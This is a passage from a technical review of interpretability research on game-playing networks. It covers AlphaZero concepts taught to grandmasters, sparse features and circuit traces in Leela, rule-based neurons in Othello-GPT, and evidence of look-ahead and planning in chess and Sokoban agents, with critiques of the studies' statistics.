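To decide which layers to study, Schut and colleagues ran the network on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmaster games. For each layer they computed the rank of the activations, which is the number of independent directions in which they vary. In layer 19, the last in the main part of the network, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for grandmaster games. In layer 23, which belongs to the policy, it was 6,771 and 6,544. The rank of the raw positions was slightly lower for AlphaZero's games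 (728 versus 730), so more varied positions do not explain the gap. Schut and colleagues treat rank as a rough proxy for the number of concepts, and conclude that AlphaZero's games contain some that human games lack. But a higher rank shows only that the games put the network into more varied states, which unusual bad moves might also do.

The researchers next test whether a concept can be taught. They collect prototypes, which are positions where the vector scores AlphaZero's chosen line above a rejected one at every step. The student is the latest version of AlphaZero's network that agrees with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20 per cent of the prototypes. The researchers train it on some of the prototypes until its policy resembles the final network's, then measure how often the two agree on the rest. They also train a second student on random positions from AlphaZero's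 games.

Student networks trained on a concept's prototypes improved faster than those trained on random positions. After 50 passes through a small set, they reached a level of agreement that had taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. They also improved more on random positions, which suggests that part of the gain was general. The prototypes may simply have been more instructive. The published curves use a student saved after 16,000 steps, which probably still had plenty of ordinary chess to learn. At that stage, Kramnik saw only a crude grasp of material in McGrath and colleagues' networks.

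This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts. The article attributes the figure to the rule for choosing the student network, so some concepts may have dropped out because no earlier network did poorly enough on them to qualify as the student, rather than because a student failed to learn them.

The last filter is for novelty. The researchers compute the main directions in which activations vary over human games and try to rebuild the concept vector from the first k of them. They do the same with AlphaZero's games, then subtract the second error from the first to get a novelty score. Errors of 0.40 for the human games and 0.35 for AlphaZero's give a score of 0.05. A concept passes only if AlphaZero's directions give the smaller error for every k they tried. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so out of 1,000 candidates about 24 would survive the first filter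 and 17 or 18 would survive both.

The vectors probably had an advantage in this test because they came from AlphaZero's games. The score also measures novelty relative to the network's activations on human games, and players can know an idea well even if it rarely appears in their games.

The filters limit what the study can show about concepts that people could never learn. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls these alien concepts, and describes the hope that few of them matter to a network's behaviour as the conjecture on which the whole field rests. The study cannot test that conjecture because it discards about 98 per cent of its candidates before showing any to a person.

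### Four grandmasters and their scores

Four grandmasters took part, all of whom have held world championship titles. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post on Lichess, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each received a different set of three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase.

In the first phase, the grandmasters chose a move in each puzzle. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and some of the lines it had calculated. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts in words or told the grandmasters which puzzles shared a concept. The puzzles were split at random between the first and third phases.

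| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 38% | 47% |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | 25% | 47% |

An earlier version of the paper gave the fourth grandmaster's final score as 44 per cent, or 7 out of 16. The journal's table changes the score to 7 out of 15 but still lists a gain of 6 percentage points, which matches the old score. With the new score, the gain is 9 points. The article also gives the number of puzzles each grandmaster saw as 36 to 48, but this counts the first set twice because the second phase reused it. Each grandmaster saw 24 to 32 different puzzles.

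Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The article gives this a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero, but an error that small is inconsistent with the article's own breakdown. The least spread-out set of changes that fits the breakdown and the average is five gains of two puzzles, three gains of one, three zeros and two losses of one. That set has a standard error of 0.32, so the gain is at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero. This is still decent evidence of an improvement if the concepts are treated as independent. If only the direction of each change is counted, a split at least as uneven as eight rises to two falls would occur by chance about one time in nine.

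### A concept one grandmaster seemed to learn

The article describes one concept in detail. The grandmaster who was taught it solved none of the first four puzzles but two of the four new ones.

In one of the early puzzles, the grandmaster moves a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moves it to g5 instead. Black attacks the bishop by moving a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. This gives the grandmaster's position, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. White is then better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king weak enough, whereas White would be lost if the pawn were still on h7.

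In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet move, queen to d2. The grandmaster said afterwards that this guards f4, keeps a black knight out of e4 and helps if White later advances a pawn to b4. That advance sacrifices a pawn directly in front of White's king, and the grandmaster called the plan "not natural".

Schut and colleagues summarise both as quiet moves that improve a piece and prepare an unconventional long-term sacrifice, but they admit that it is unclear exactly what the two have in common. They also computed how the concept's vector relates to those of known concepts, and found links with White's space and with recapturing. Both links fit the puzzles, but they would also fit many other positions.

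The article suggests several possible reasons why the five concepts brought no improvement, including harder puzzles, concepts that are difficult to teach, and overthinking. It omits the players' individual answers to protect their privacy, so readers cannot follow a failed concept from puzzle to puzzle. Chance alone could produce such a failure. Suppose a grandmaster can solve three of a concept's eight puzzles, with or without teaching. Three puzzles cannot be divided evenly between the phases, so with a random draw the score rises half the time and falls the other half.

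### Other reasons for the improvement

The same kind of luck affects the individual totals. The grandmaster with the lowest first score gained the most and the one with the highest gained the least, as we would expect if the first scores were partly luck.

Even if the improvement is real, the grandmasters may have learned something more general than the concepts. After studying a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a player could conclude that the obvious move is usually wrong in these puzzles and spend more time on odd moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players who routinely look for hidden ideas. They could have distinguished the two explanations by showing other grandmasters equally surprising AlphaZero moves unrelated to the tested concepts. They made a comparison of this kind with student networks but not with grandmasters, and they did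 not include an untaught group of grandmasters.

*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) shows how such a comparison can work. People learned a task from earlier players over several generations, and only some groups had machines among their first teachers. The machines' strategy involved deliberately accepting losses. In the generation that could learn directly from machines, the groups with machine teachers earned about 405 more in reward than the human-only groups, and they were still 229 ahead three generations later. The researchers separately recorded how many players could describe the strategy.

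*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* raises a different objection. Strong players may know an idea and see it in the position but reject the move because they miss something later in the line. Provoking a pawn to h6 is a familiar idea, but the bishop move is hard because players must calculate that a queen sacrifice four moves later works only with the pawn on h6. The grandmaster's first answer could therefore reflect weaker calculation than AlphaZero's rather than a missing concept. This would explain the low first scores but not why scores rose, unless the examples taught players which lines deserve more calculation.

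Another difficulty is that an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. The concepts came from positions in which a slightly weaker AlphaZero network preferred a different move, so a "wrong" answer was not necessarily a bad move. A player might get better at predicting AlphaZero without getting better at chess. Checking every answer with a long engine search would show how much the players' moves had improved.

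The puzzles also test the concept only indirectly. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes having a machine teach people one of its concepts in a conversation, with examples and quizzes, and then asking them to predict whether the concept applies to a new position. For AlphaZero, this would mean asking a grandmaster to sort positions that satisfy a concept vector from similar ones that do not. A player who had only learned to look for strange moves should do poorly.

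### Contrasting plans in Leela

In *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, Poupart (2024) extended the method to Leela. Poupart trained a single dictionary of 2,048 sparse features on lines from 200,000 positions, instead of fitting one vector per plan. Each example combined the activations for the starting position with those for a later position in either a preferred or an inferior line.

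The features fall into two groups. Common features should describe what the two lines share, such as the pawn structure they started from, and differentiating features should describe what sets them apart. For each pair of lines, training adds the penalty

Σ |c⁺ − c⁻| + Σ |d⁺ · d⁻|,

where c and d are the activities of the common and differentiating features, and the signs mark the preferred and inferior lines. A common feature that is active at 0.5 in one line and 0.4 in the other costs 0.1. A differentiating feature with the same activities costs 0.2, but it costs nothing if it is active in only one line.

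Some of the features seem meaningful. One is active on the king, a safe square for it, and the path between them. Another appears to mark a rook's threats, such as a square from which it can give check. But Poupart picked these examples by hand, and other features are useless. Some respond to a single square, such as a1, and others to one line of play, like an entry in a lookup table.

The numbers are weak too. If the differentiating features captured why one line is better, a linear probe should be able to use them to tell preferred lines from inferior ones. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.566 with the differentiating features, 0.537 with the common ones and 0.578 with both. Guessing would score about 0.5 if both kinds of line were equally frequent. (Poupart's text says that the common features did better, which contradicts the table.)

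The way the lines were chosen may be one cause. Poupart selected moves with a formula based on the network's outputs for each position, not with a full tree search. Most versions of the formula that reached the final trials lost matches against the plain policy, so the "preferred" lines may often have been no better than the others. Labels that noisy might produce features like these even if the network had clear concepts for its plans.

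Lomasov and colleagues also adapted the smallest-norm vector to another chess network, but they used it for the six known strategic concepts covered earlier. Their work therefore does not test whether unnamed concepts can be found or taught.

### Learning without a written rule

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* describes Donald Michie's three levels of machine learning. A weak learner gets better at predicting from data, a strong learner also states what it has learned in explicit symbols, and an ultra-strong learner also teaches people to use it. The grandmaster study was designed to reach the third level without the second. Stating knowledge is a separate achievement from teaching it, since one of the written rules that Ai and colleagues tested made people play worse, while the grandmasters appeared to improve without any rules.

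The study is a limited negative result for stating such concepts as rules. A concept vector gives an exact condition, but checking it requires AlphaZero's network and search. Whatever the grandmasters learned, they did not state it as rules. The researchers' descriptions name a type of plan without saying when to choose it. In another of their examples, AlphaZero withdraws its queen from an attack on Black's king to regroup on the other side of the board. They label the idea as manoeuvres across the whole board, and warn that any label oversimplifies it. A player who applied that label as a rule would often abandon a winning attack.

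Schut and colleagues argue that describing a new concept in words will make it resemble old ones, because words come with existing ideas attached. They also argue that a truly new concept may need a new term. Such a concept could still be stated as a rule, since zugzwang was once a new term and a beginner can learn its definition in a sentence. The grandmasters wrote down their thoughts at every stage, but nobody turned those notes into conditions and tested them on new positions, so it is still unknown whether the concepts can be stated as rules.

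Written explanations may not help either. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) compared people who taught themselves a problem-solving strategy with people who read explanations by a language model or an expert, and concluded that the language model's explanations were not yet good enough for teaching. Cui and colleagues found that giving language models the correct concept names for a chess puzzle usually improved their play little, if at all.

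Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, also contrast good lines with inferior ones, but they require the difference to be stated as a rule. Their system, BinProp, does not use the engine's activations. A language model generates yes-or-no conditions as short programs, and BinProp keeps those that hold more often in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones. For example, "The player to move is ahead in material" holds in 61.5 per cent of the winning positions and 5.5 per cent of the losing ones. To explain a move, BinProp picks the conditions that best separate positions after Stockfish's choice from positions after a weaker move, favouring conditions that are useful in general.

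The test also includes positions from the good line in which the player later went wrong and lost the advantage. These expose conditions such as "Black has a pawn on d6", which may separate two lines but have nothing to do with why one is better. Each condition is tested on eight positions of each kind and scored by its accuracy on the kind where it does worst. Over 100 starting positions, the best language model, Fable 5, averaged 0.296 with BinProp and 0.031 without it. That is a large improvement, but answering at random for each position would average about 0.35, since it would usually get about three of the eight right even in the worst group. BinProp's rules are readable, but most fail on at least one kind of position.

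Press and Golubev also asked 15 titled players to judge which of two explanations was better, one with BinProp and one without. The players preferred the explanation with BinProp in 59.9 per cent of 232 comparisons (95 per cent confidence interval 48.5 to 70.9). They did not have to use either explanation to find a move.

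## Describing a network's internal features by rules

BinProp's conditions describe only the positions a program prefers, but researchers can also write conditions for the parts of a network. They pick a part, look at the positions that activate it most and write down what those positions have in common. A correct description should also predict when the part is active in other positions. The obvious part to start with is a neuron, a unit that produces one number in a layer, but in most networks single neurons are hard to describe.

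### Why single neurons mix meanings

A network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. Researchers call this superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores a fork as (1, 0), a pin as (0, 1) and an open file as (0.7, 0.7). The first neuron is active for both forks and open files, so no sensible rule describes when it is active. Superposition works if few features occur at once. Activations of (0.7, 0.7) could mean an open file, or a fork and a pin at 70 per cent strength each, but if all three are rare, the open file is the better guess.

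Sparse decomposition relies on the same assumption. It learns many more directions than the layer has neurons and describes each position's activations with only a few of them. These directions are the sparse features that Poupart also looked for in Leela.

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, argue that attention heads mix meanings too. They cite a type of head in language models that turns "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2", but also handles acronyms. In another study they cite, more than 90 per cent of the heads in GPT-2, an early language model, could not be interpreted. Conversely, about a quarter of the attention units they extracted from language models were spread over several heads.

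### Transcoders and Lorsa

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* applies sparse decomposition to Leela's BT4 network. Each of BT4's 15 layers has attention and an MLP, a small network that processes each square separately. The researchers trained a sparse substitute for the attention and another for the MLP in every layer, using positions from human games on Lichess.

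The substitute for the MLP is a transcoder. It computes

z = TopK(W_E · x + b_E)

ŷ = W_D · z + b_D.

Here x is the list of numbers that enters the MLP for one square. The encoder W_E, with its constants b_E, computes a score for each feature. TopK keeps the K highest scores and sets the others to zero. The decoder W_D contains an output direction for each feature, and ŷ is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its score, plus the constants b_D. Training brings ŷ as close as possible to the MLP's real output. With the three directions in the example and an input of (0.7, 0.7), the scores are 0.7 for a fork, 0.7 for a pin and 0.98 for an open file, so K = 1 keeps only the open file. Each BT4 transcoder has 16,384 features and uses K = 30.

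The counterpart for attention is Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), which He and colleagues developed. An ordinary attention head passes on a list of numbers for each square, while a Lorsa feature produces just one. To compute that number for h7, the feature reads one number from every square, multiplies each by how much h7 attends to that square, and adds the results. If it reads 2 from d3 with an attention of 0.6, and 0.1 from each of the others with a combined attention of 0.4, the total is 1.24, of which 1.2 comes from d3. Researchers can therefore see which squares the information came from. Each layer has 16,384 Lorsa features too, with 30 active per square.

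The substitutes' errors were less than 30 per cent as large as the outputs they imitated, and the substitutes explained more than 60 per cent of the variation in every layer. Attention in the middle layers was the hardest to imitate.

A close copy may still have features that mean nothing to a chess player. When *Playing Dumb* (2026) decomposes Maia-2, a network that predicts human moves, it therefore also checks the features against 93 labelled chess concepts.

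### Scoring a rule by precision and recall

To interpret a BT4 feature, the researchers looked at the squares where it was most active, wrote a rule, and had a program check it on a sample of positions. They counted a feature as active on a square if its activation there exceeded 10 per cent of its maximum.

A rule's precision is the share of a feature's activations for which the rule holds, and its recall is the share of the squares satisfying the rule on which the feature is active. One feature in the last layer has the rule "This is the square that the policy's favourite move goes to", with a precision of 99.2 per cent and a recall of 78.7 per cent. Each position has one such square, so in 1,000 positions the feature would be active on about 787 of the 1,000 squares that satisfy the rule and about six that don't.

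Another feature in the same layer has the rule "This is the square that the favourite move starts from". Its precision is 88.0 per cent, but its recall is 1.7 per cent. In 1,000 positions it would be active about 19 times, 17 of them on the right square, and would miss the other 983. The rule is usually true when the feature is active, but it can't be used to predict when the feature will be active. It must omit some further condition, such as the type of piece or the part of the board. The researchers suspect that low recall often results from feature splitting, in which the network divides what people regard as one concept among many narrower features. It would take about 59 features like this one to mark the starting square in every position, even if they never overlapped.

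| Rule: the feature is active on… | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| A piece that the player's pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| A square the player's bishop can reach | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| A square where the player's queen or rook can give check | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| A square from which the opponent's queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| A square of the same colour as the one under the player's king | 100% | 8.6% |

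The simplest rules do best, and most of the tactical ones are less precise. However, precision figures for different rules aren't directly comparable. A feature that was active at random would score 50 per cent on the last rule, because half of the board's squares have the same colour as the king's, but only 1.6 per cent on the rule about the favourite move's starting square.

The rules for the favourite move are also not stated rules in the full sense, because checking them requires running the network. They show where the network stores its choice but not what the network based it on.

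Three chess players, rated above 2100, 2000 and 1000, scored features and neurons from 1 to 5 on how consistent the positions that activated them were. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, Lorsa features 3.73 and ordinary neurons 2.05. The Lorsa score might have been higher if the players had seen which squares the information came from. The decomposition clearly produces units that look more coherent to people than neurons do, but the players didn't have to predict where a feature would be active next. Monroe and colleagues also report features for forks, pins and less familiar patterns in Maia-3, the successor to Maia-2.

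### A mate in one with 28.8 per cent of the policy

The researchers used the features to trace a mistake by BT4 in a position where White can checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4's policy assigns that move a probability of only 28.8 per cent, compared with 35.8 per cent for capturing a knight on g7 with a pawn and 26.1 per cent for capturing on d7 with the queen. Such mistakes are rare; BT4 solved 99.6 per cent of 20,000 mate-in-one puzzles without search.

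To build the trace for a move, the researchers deleted each active feature in turn, recorded how the move's probability changed, and kept the 200 features with the largest effects. They then tested which of these features affected one another.

The mate works because White's bishop on d3 protects the queen on h7. Three Lorsa features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry information about the bishop from d3 to h7. When the researchers cut that link in all three, the mate's probability fell from 28.8 to 23.4 per cent. When they subtracted double each feature's contribution, it fell to 0.7 per cent. They conclude that several layers carry the same information, so removing a little of it has little effect. The smaller drop is the safer evidence, because subtracting double the contribution leaves a negative amount of the feature, which may never occur in play.

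A knight on g7 stops Black's rook on f7 from defending h7. A feature for squares the rook covers is active on g7 but not on h7. Copying the feature's activation from g7 to h7 lowered the mate's probability to 9.3 per cent and weakened later features for queen attacks on h7, which is consistent with the network now treating that square as defended.

The most surprising influence was White's pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate. Removing it raised the mate's probability to 91.7 per cent, and deleting the feature for the player's own pawns at g2 alone raised it to 90.6 per cent. The pawn protects White's queen on h3 and shields the king. The researchers argue that the network gives this defensive role too much weight and so favours safe moves over an immediate win.

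They tested two links in this chain. Deleting the pawn feature weakened a feature for queen exchanges by 37 per cent, but subtracting the queen-exchange feature twice raised the mate's probability by 3.6 percentage points. Copying a feature for rook threats from g2 to g7 lowered the pawn capture's probability by 3.2 points. Deleting the pawn feature had shifted the mate's probability by 62 points and the pawn capture's by 35, so the two links explain only a small part of the effect.

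The network's raw scores, which it converts into probabilities by comparing the moves with one another, show where most of the change came from:

| Move | Score before | Score without the pawn feature |
|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, mate | 2.04 | 3.53 |
| Pawn takes g7 | 2.26 | −0.79 |
| Queen takes d7 | 1.95 | −2.24 |

The mate's score rose, but the other two scores fell by much more. Even if the mate's score hadn't changed, its probability would have risen to about 68 per cent. The pawn on g2 thus mainly makes the other captures more attractive, which is reasonable, since they are safer when the queen is protected and the king is sheltered. The trace doesn't show why the network doesn't rate an immediate mate far above any capture, however safe.

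### Neurons that follow rules in Othello

Nobody has a complete list of the rules that a strong chess network should contain. Othello-GPT, the network trained on lists of Othello moves, is easier to check because its only task is to predict legal moves. A move in Othello is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour.

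Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained the network on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time. The errors add up over a game if the network picks moves at random according to its probabilities. When Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, generated 1,000 games this way, 115 of them contained an illegal move.

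Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, looked for rules in single neurons, without a sparse decomposition. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts its activation from up to four successive tests. The tests check whether a square is empty, the player's or the opponent's, which move came last, and which discs it flipped. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in activation (R² above 0.7) for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Weighted sums of the same inputs did worse.

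To turn a tree into a logical rule, the program sorts the leaves into high and low predicted activations. Each path to a high leaf becomes a list of conditions joined by "and", and the paths are joined by "or". The program also tidies the conditions. If a path establishes that a square is neither empty nor the opponent's, for example, the rule says that the square is the player's. A typical path might read:

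*C1 is empty, D2 is the opponent's and E3 is mine.*

These are the conditions for a legal move on C1 along a diagonal. Given such a pattern, the program can list every neuron whose rule the pattern satisfies.

Singh and colleagues tested the rules by replacing the well-described neurons with the trees that describe them. The network still predicted legal moves accurately, whereas deleting those neurons reduced accuracy sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6. The trees therefore reproduce much of what these neurons contribute.

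In the second, more specific test, the researchers took each of the 60 playable squares and deleted the neurons whose rules matched one pattern that makes a move there legal, such as a diagonal. They then compared positions where this pattern made the move legal with positions where a different pattern did, such as a row.

| Effect on the move's probability | Matching pattern | Other pattern |
|---|---|---|
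| Average drop, in percentage points | 5.7 | 3.1 |
| Fell below 10% of its original value | 28.7% of cases | 9.4% of cases |
| Fell below 1% of its original value | 5.8% of cases | 1.5% of cases |

The paper's abstract describes the effect as 5 to 10 times stronger for the matching pattern. That is roughly right for the stricter measures on the 48 squares away from the centre, but the average drop over all squares is less than twice as large. The rules identify neurons that matter for a particular pattern, but in more than 70 per cent of cases the move kept at least a tenth of its probability, so other parts of the network must also recognise that it is legal.

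### Many heuristics or one algorithm

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues had earlier found many such neurons by hand in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024). They counted 1,036 patterns that can make a move legal, one for each combination of starting square, direction and length, and identified 610 neurons that each detect a group of patterns for one move almost perfectly, with an F1 score above 0.99. They concluded that the network relies on many local rules of thumb rather than one compact procedure.

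Some of these rules are wrong on their own. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a working note from the project, describes this one:

*If A4 has just been played and B4 and C4 are not empty, move B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".*

The rule is right if the move to A4 flipped these discs, but it also applies when B4 or C4 was not flipped and still belongs to the player now to move. In such cases the network at first leans towards the wrong board, and later layers correct it. So a rule can accurately describe what part of the network does and still be wrong about the game. The note proposes that the network works out the whole board by adding up many rules like this, but bases this on a single example.

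Readers of the post objected that any fast parallel procedure would look like a mass of unrelated local tests from the inside. One commenter compared the network to a program that checks every square in a loop. If all the checks run at once, an observer sees only separate tests, even though a few lines of code generated them. By this reasoning, the 1,036 patterns are one rule, because the definition of a legal move produces them all. Another commenter pointed out that the network has only eight layers to work out the result of up to 60 moves, so it can't replay the game one move at a time. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues accept that they can't rule out a compact algorithm alongside the heuristics.

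Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, offer some support for the critics. Reading the board from Othello-GPT normally takes 192 separate directions, one for each combination of square and state (empty, mine or theirs). They built a probe that combines one part for the square with another for its state. It read the board with 99 per cent accuracy, using 42 per cent fewer numbers than the separate directions. Neighbouring squares also tended to have similar parts. So the directions share some structure. This finding concerns how the network stores the board and doesn't show how it determines which moves are legal. Lee and colleagues also do not claim that the network itself works with the two parts.

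### From rules for parts to the whole network

BT4's sparse substitutes have 491,520 features, and *Tracing the Thought* gives scores for 21 of them. The researchers chose these as examples of features they could interpret, so the table doesn't show what share of all the features can be described by a rule. Scoring a random sample would give an estimate of that share. The researchers also report that they could not interpret some features, including ones that are active in very many positions, and that language models were still unreliable at writing the descriptions.

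A stricter test would replace the features with their rules and check whether the network still chose the same moves. Singh and colleagues did this with their trees, but the BT4 study only compared each rule with its own feature. Low recall would be a serious problem here. For example, the starting-square rule holds about 50 times as often as its feature is active, so replacing the feature with the rule would switch it on in hundreds of positions where it is normally off.

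Even a perfect rule of this kind describes only when a neuron is active, not what it then does, so two neurons can have the same rule and opposite effects. Singh and colleagues ranked neurons by how well they detected that the disc on G2 had just flipped. Of the top four, two passed on the information that G2 now belonged to the opponent, while the other two did something else. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues also found neurons for legal patterns in the last layer, but these lowered the probability of the legal move.

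Rules that describe individual features well may also leave gaps when combined. Cao and colleagues compared eight methods of decomposing Othello-GPT, each with a similar number of features active at a time. They measured how well the features that reliably identified a square's contents could together reconstruct the whole board. F1 scores ranged from 0.464 to 0.938. With the weakest method, each selected feature had an accurate label, but together the features missed much of the board.

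Other parts have no short rule. In Othello-GPT's layer 5, 1,135 neurons fell below the 0.7 threshold. Some may follow rules that are too long for the trees. A path with four questions can check four squares, which is enough for 596 of the 1,036 patterns. The other 440 involve five to eight squares. Deeper trees might capture those, but the rules would be longer. Singh and colleagues expect that other neurons work only in groups or respond to continuously varying quantities, and a deeper tree for each neuron wouldn't help with those.

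Even where every rule is good, the number of rules is a problem. With 30 features active per square in each of 30 substitutes, BT4 produces 57,600 activations to explain in a single position. The trace of the missed mate reduced these to 200, still far more than a player could follow, and a trace for one move is little help in explaining the next. When the researchers compared the 100 most influential features for each of the policy's two top-ranked moves in a position, an average of about 13 features appeared in both lists, or 7 per cent of the combined set.

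Merging similar features would shorten the list somewhat. The three features that carry the bishop's influence to h7 have similar output directions, with cosine similarities between 0.82 and 0.97 (1 means identical), so one rule about bishops could cover all three. In Othello, the same kind of merging reduces 1,036 patterns to one sentence, but the researchers knew that sentence before they examined the network.

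## Look-ahead inside the network and what overrides it

A chess network's choices, like the legal moves in Othello, might come from a short procedure instead of a long list of patterns. The obvious candidate is a search like the one chess programs run. Leela computes its policy in a single pass through 15 layers, without a game tree. If those layers perform their own search, rules about the current position, such as "forks are good", will miss much of how the network chooses.

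### Traces of a future move in Leela

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for such a search in Leela's policy network. They did not expect to find it in every position, since players can judge many positions without calculating. They began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a principal variation of at least three moves, counting each side's moves separately. They kept the 22,500 or so that Leela solved but a smaller, weaker Leela network did not.

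In their main example, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn takes it, and White mates by moving a rook to h4. A network that looks ahead should hold information about the rook move somewhere. The researchers guessed that this information would be on h4, where the rook lands.

To test this, they altered each puzzle slightly, for example by adding or removing a piece, so that the solution no longer worked. They chose alterations that had a large effect on Leela's choice but a small one on the weaker network's. Then they swapped activations from the altered position into Leela's run on the original puzzle, one square and one layer at a time. They measured the effect in log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the right move.

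At layer 10, replacing the activations on the third move's landing square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. For comparison, the researchers replaced the activations on the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square. This lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to cut 50 per cent to 37 per cent.

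In the last layers, the first move's landing square mattered most, so information seems to travel from h4 to g6. Much of it passes through one attention head, head 12 in layer 12. A head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 links, one for each ordered pair of squares. In 29.8 per cent of puzzles, this head's strongest link was the one carrying information from the third move's landing square to the first's. Deleting that link lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. A drop of 1.5 cuts a probability of 50 per cent to about 18 per cent. Deleting the head's other 4,095 links together had a much smaller effect.

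Other heads seem to compute what the third move would achieve. Of the network's 360 heads, 78 attend mainly to squares that a knight, bishop or rook could reach. If the third move was a rook move, for example, the researchers blocked the rook heads from passing on information from the square where the rook would land. In puzzles that continued beyond the third move, blocking heads in this way lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or choosing a random square, had little effect.

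Finally, the team trained a probe to find the third move's landing square. It gives each square y the score

(U · h(y)) · (V · h(1)) + c,

where h(y) is the list of activations for y, h(1) is the list for the first move's landing square, U and V are tables of learned weights, and c is a constant. The square with the highest score was the right one in 92 per cent of puzzles, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on an untrained network. The figure applies only to puzzles that Leela solves and that have a single best line.

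These results are strong evidence that Leela's choice depends on information about a move two plies later, but they reveal less about how the network obtains that information. A network that had memorised "knight sacrifice on g6, rook mates on the h-file" as a single pattern would also need information about h4. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that they have no precise description of the algorithm and did not test whether Leela compares different lines. Their filter also favoured sacrifices. In 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply captures the piece that has just moved, compared with 47 per cent before filtering. The effects were weaker in the other selected puzzles.

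### Longer lines and alternatives

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* applies the same methods to lines of five and seven moves. Probes were less accurate at finding the landing squares of later moves, but even for the seventh move they were more accurate than probes on a random network.

How much the fifth move mattered depended on the geometry of the line. Swapping activations on its landing square had a strong effect when the opponent had captured each of the player's first two pieces as it landed, but hardly any when the fifth move recaptured a piece that had just moved. Head 12 in layer 12 responded to the same geometry at different points in a line, which suggests a reusable step instead of one built for the third move. But this head mattered more in lines that ended in checkmate, while head 17 in the same layer mattered more in other lines. The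 network may therefore use a general procedure with special cases, or a collection of fairly general patterns.

The study also used 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each with a probability of about a half. Disturbing the third move of one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move. This suggests that Leela represents both lines at once. It is weaker evidence that Leela compares them, because the probabilities must add up to one, so lowering one move's probability raises the other's.

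The evidence for look-ahead is also incomplete for the opponent's replies. Probes could identify the squares where the replies landed, but swapping activations on those squares had no sizeable effect unless one of the player's own moves used the same square. A search that ignored replies would be useless in chess, so either the network handles them in a way that swapping doesn't detect, or it isn't searching in the usual sense. According to the study, its results cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

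### Planning in Sokoban networks

The evidence is clearer in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes through a maze onto marked targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Both studies described here examine a type of network that learns by trial and error, without a built-in search or model of the game. It runs its three layers three times before each action and carries its activations over to the next action.

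Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, required a planning network to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. They trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the player would later push a box off it and in which direction. Drawn as arrows, these predictions formed routes that grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. In some levels the network first laid out an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before acting, the arrows predicted its later actions more accurately.

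They then built levels with a short and a long route, and changed the activations to erase the short route and start the long one. Changing the third layer's activations this way made the player walk the long way in 98.8 per cent of trials, compared with 27.8 per cent for random changes of similar size. It made the player push a box the long way in 80.6 per cent of trials, compared with 4.1 per cent for random changes.

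Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of this process to individual weights in another network of the same design. The network has 96 channels, each with one number per square, and 59 of them store paths. A high number in a "push right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. The network builds a path in four steps:

1. Boxes, targets and the player activate the path channels on nearby squares.
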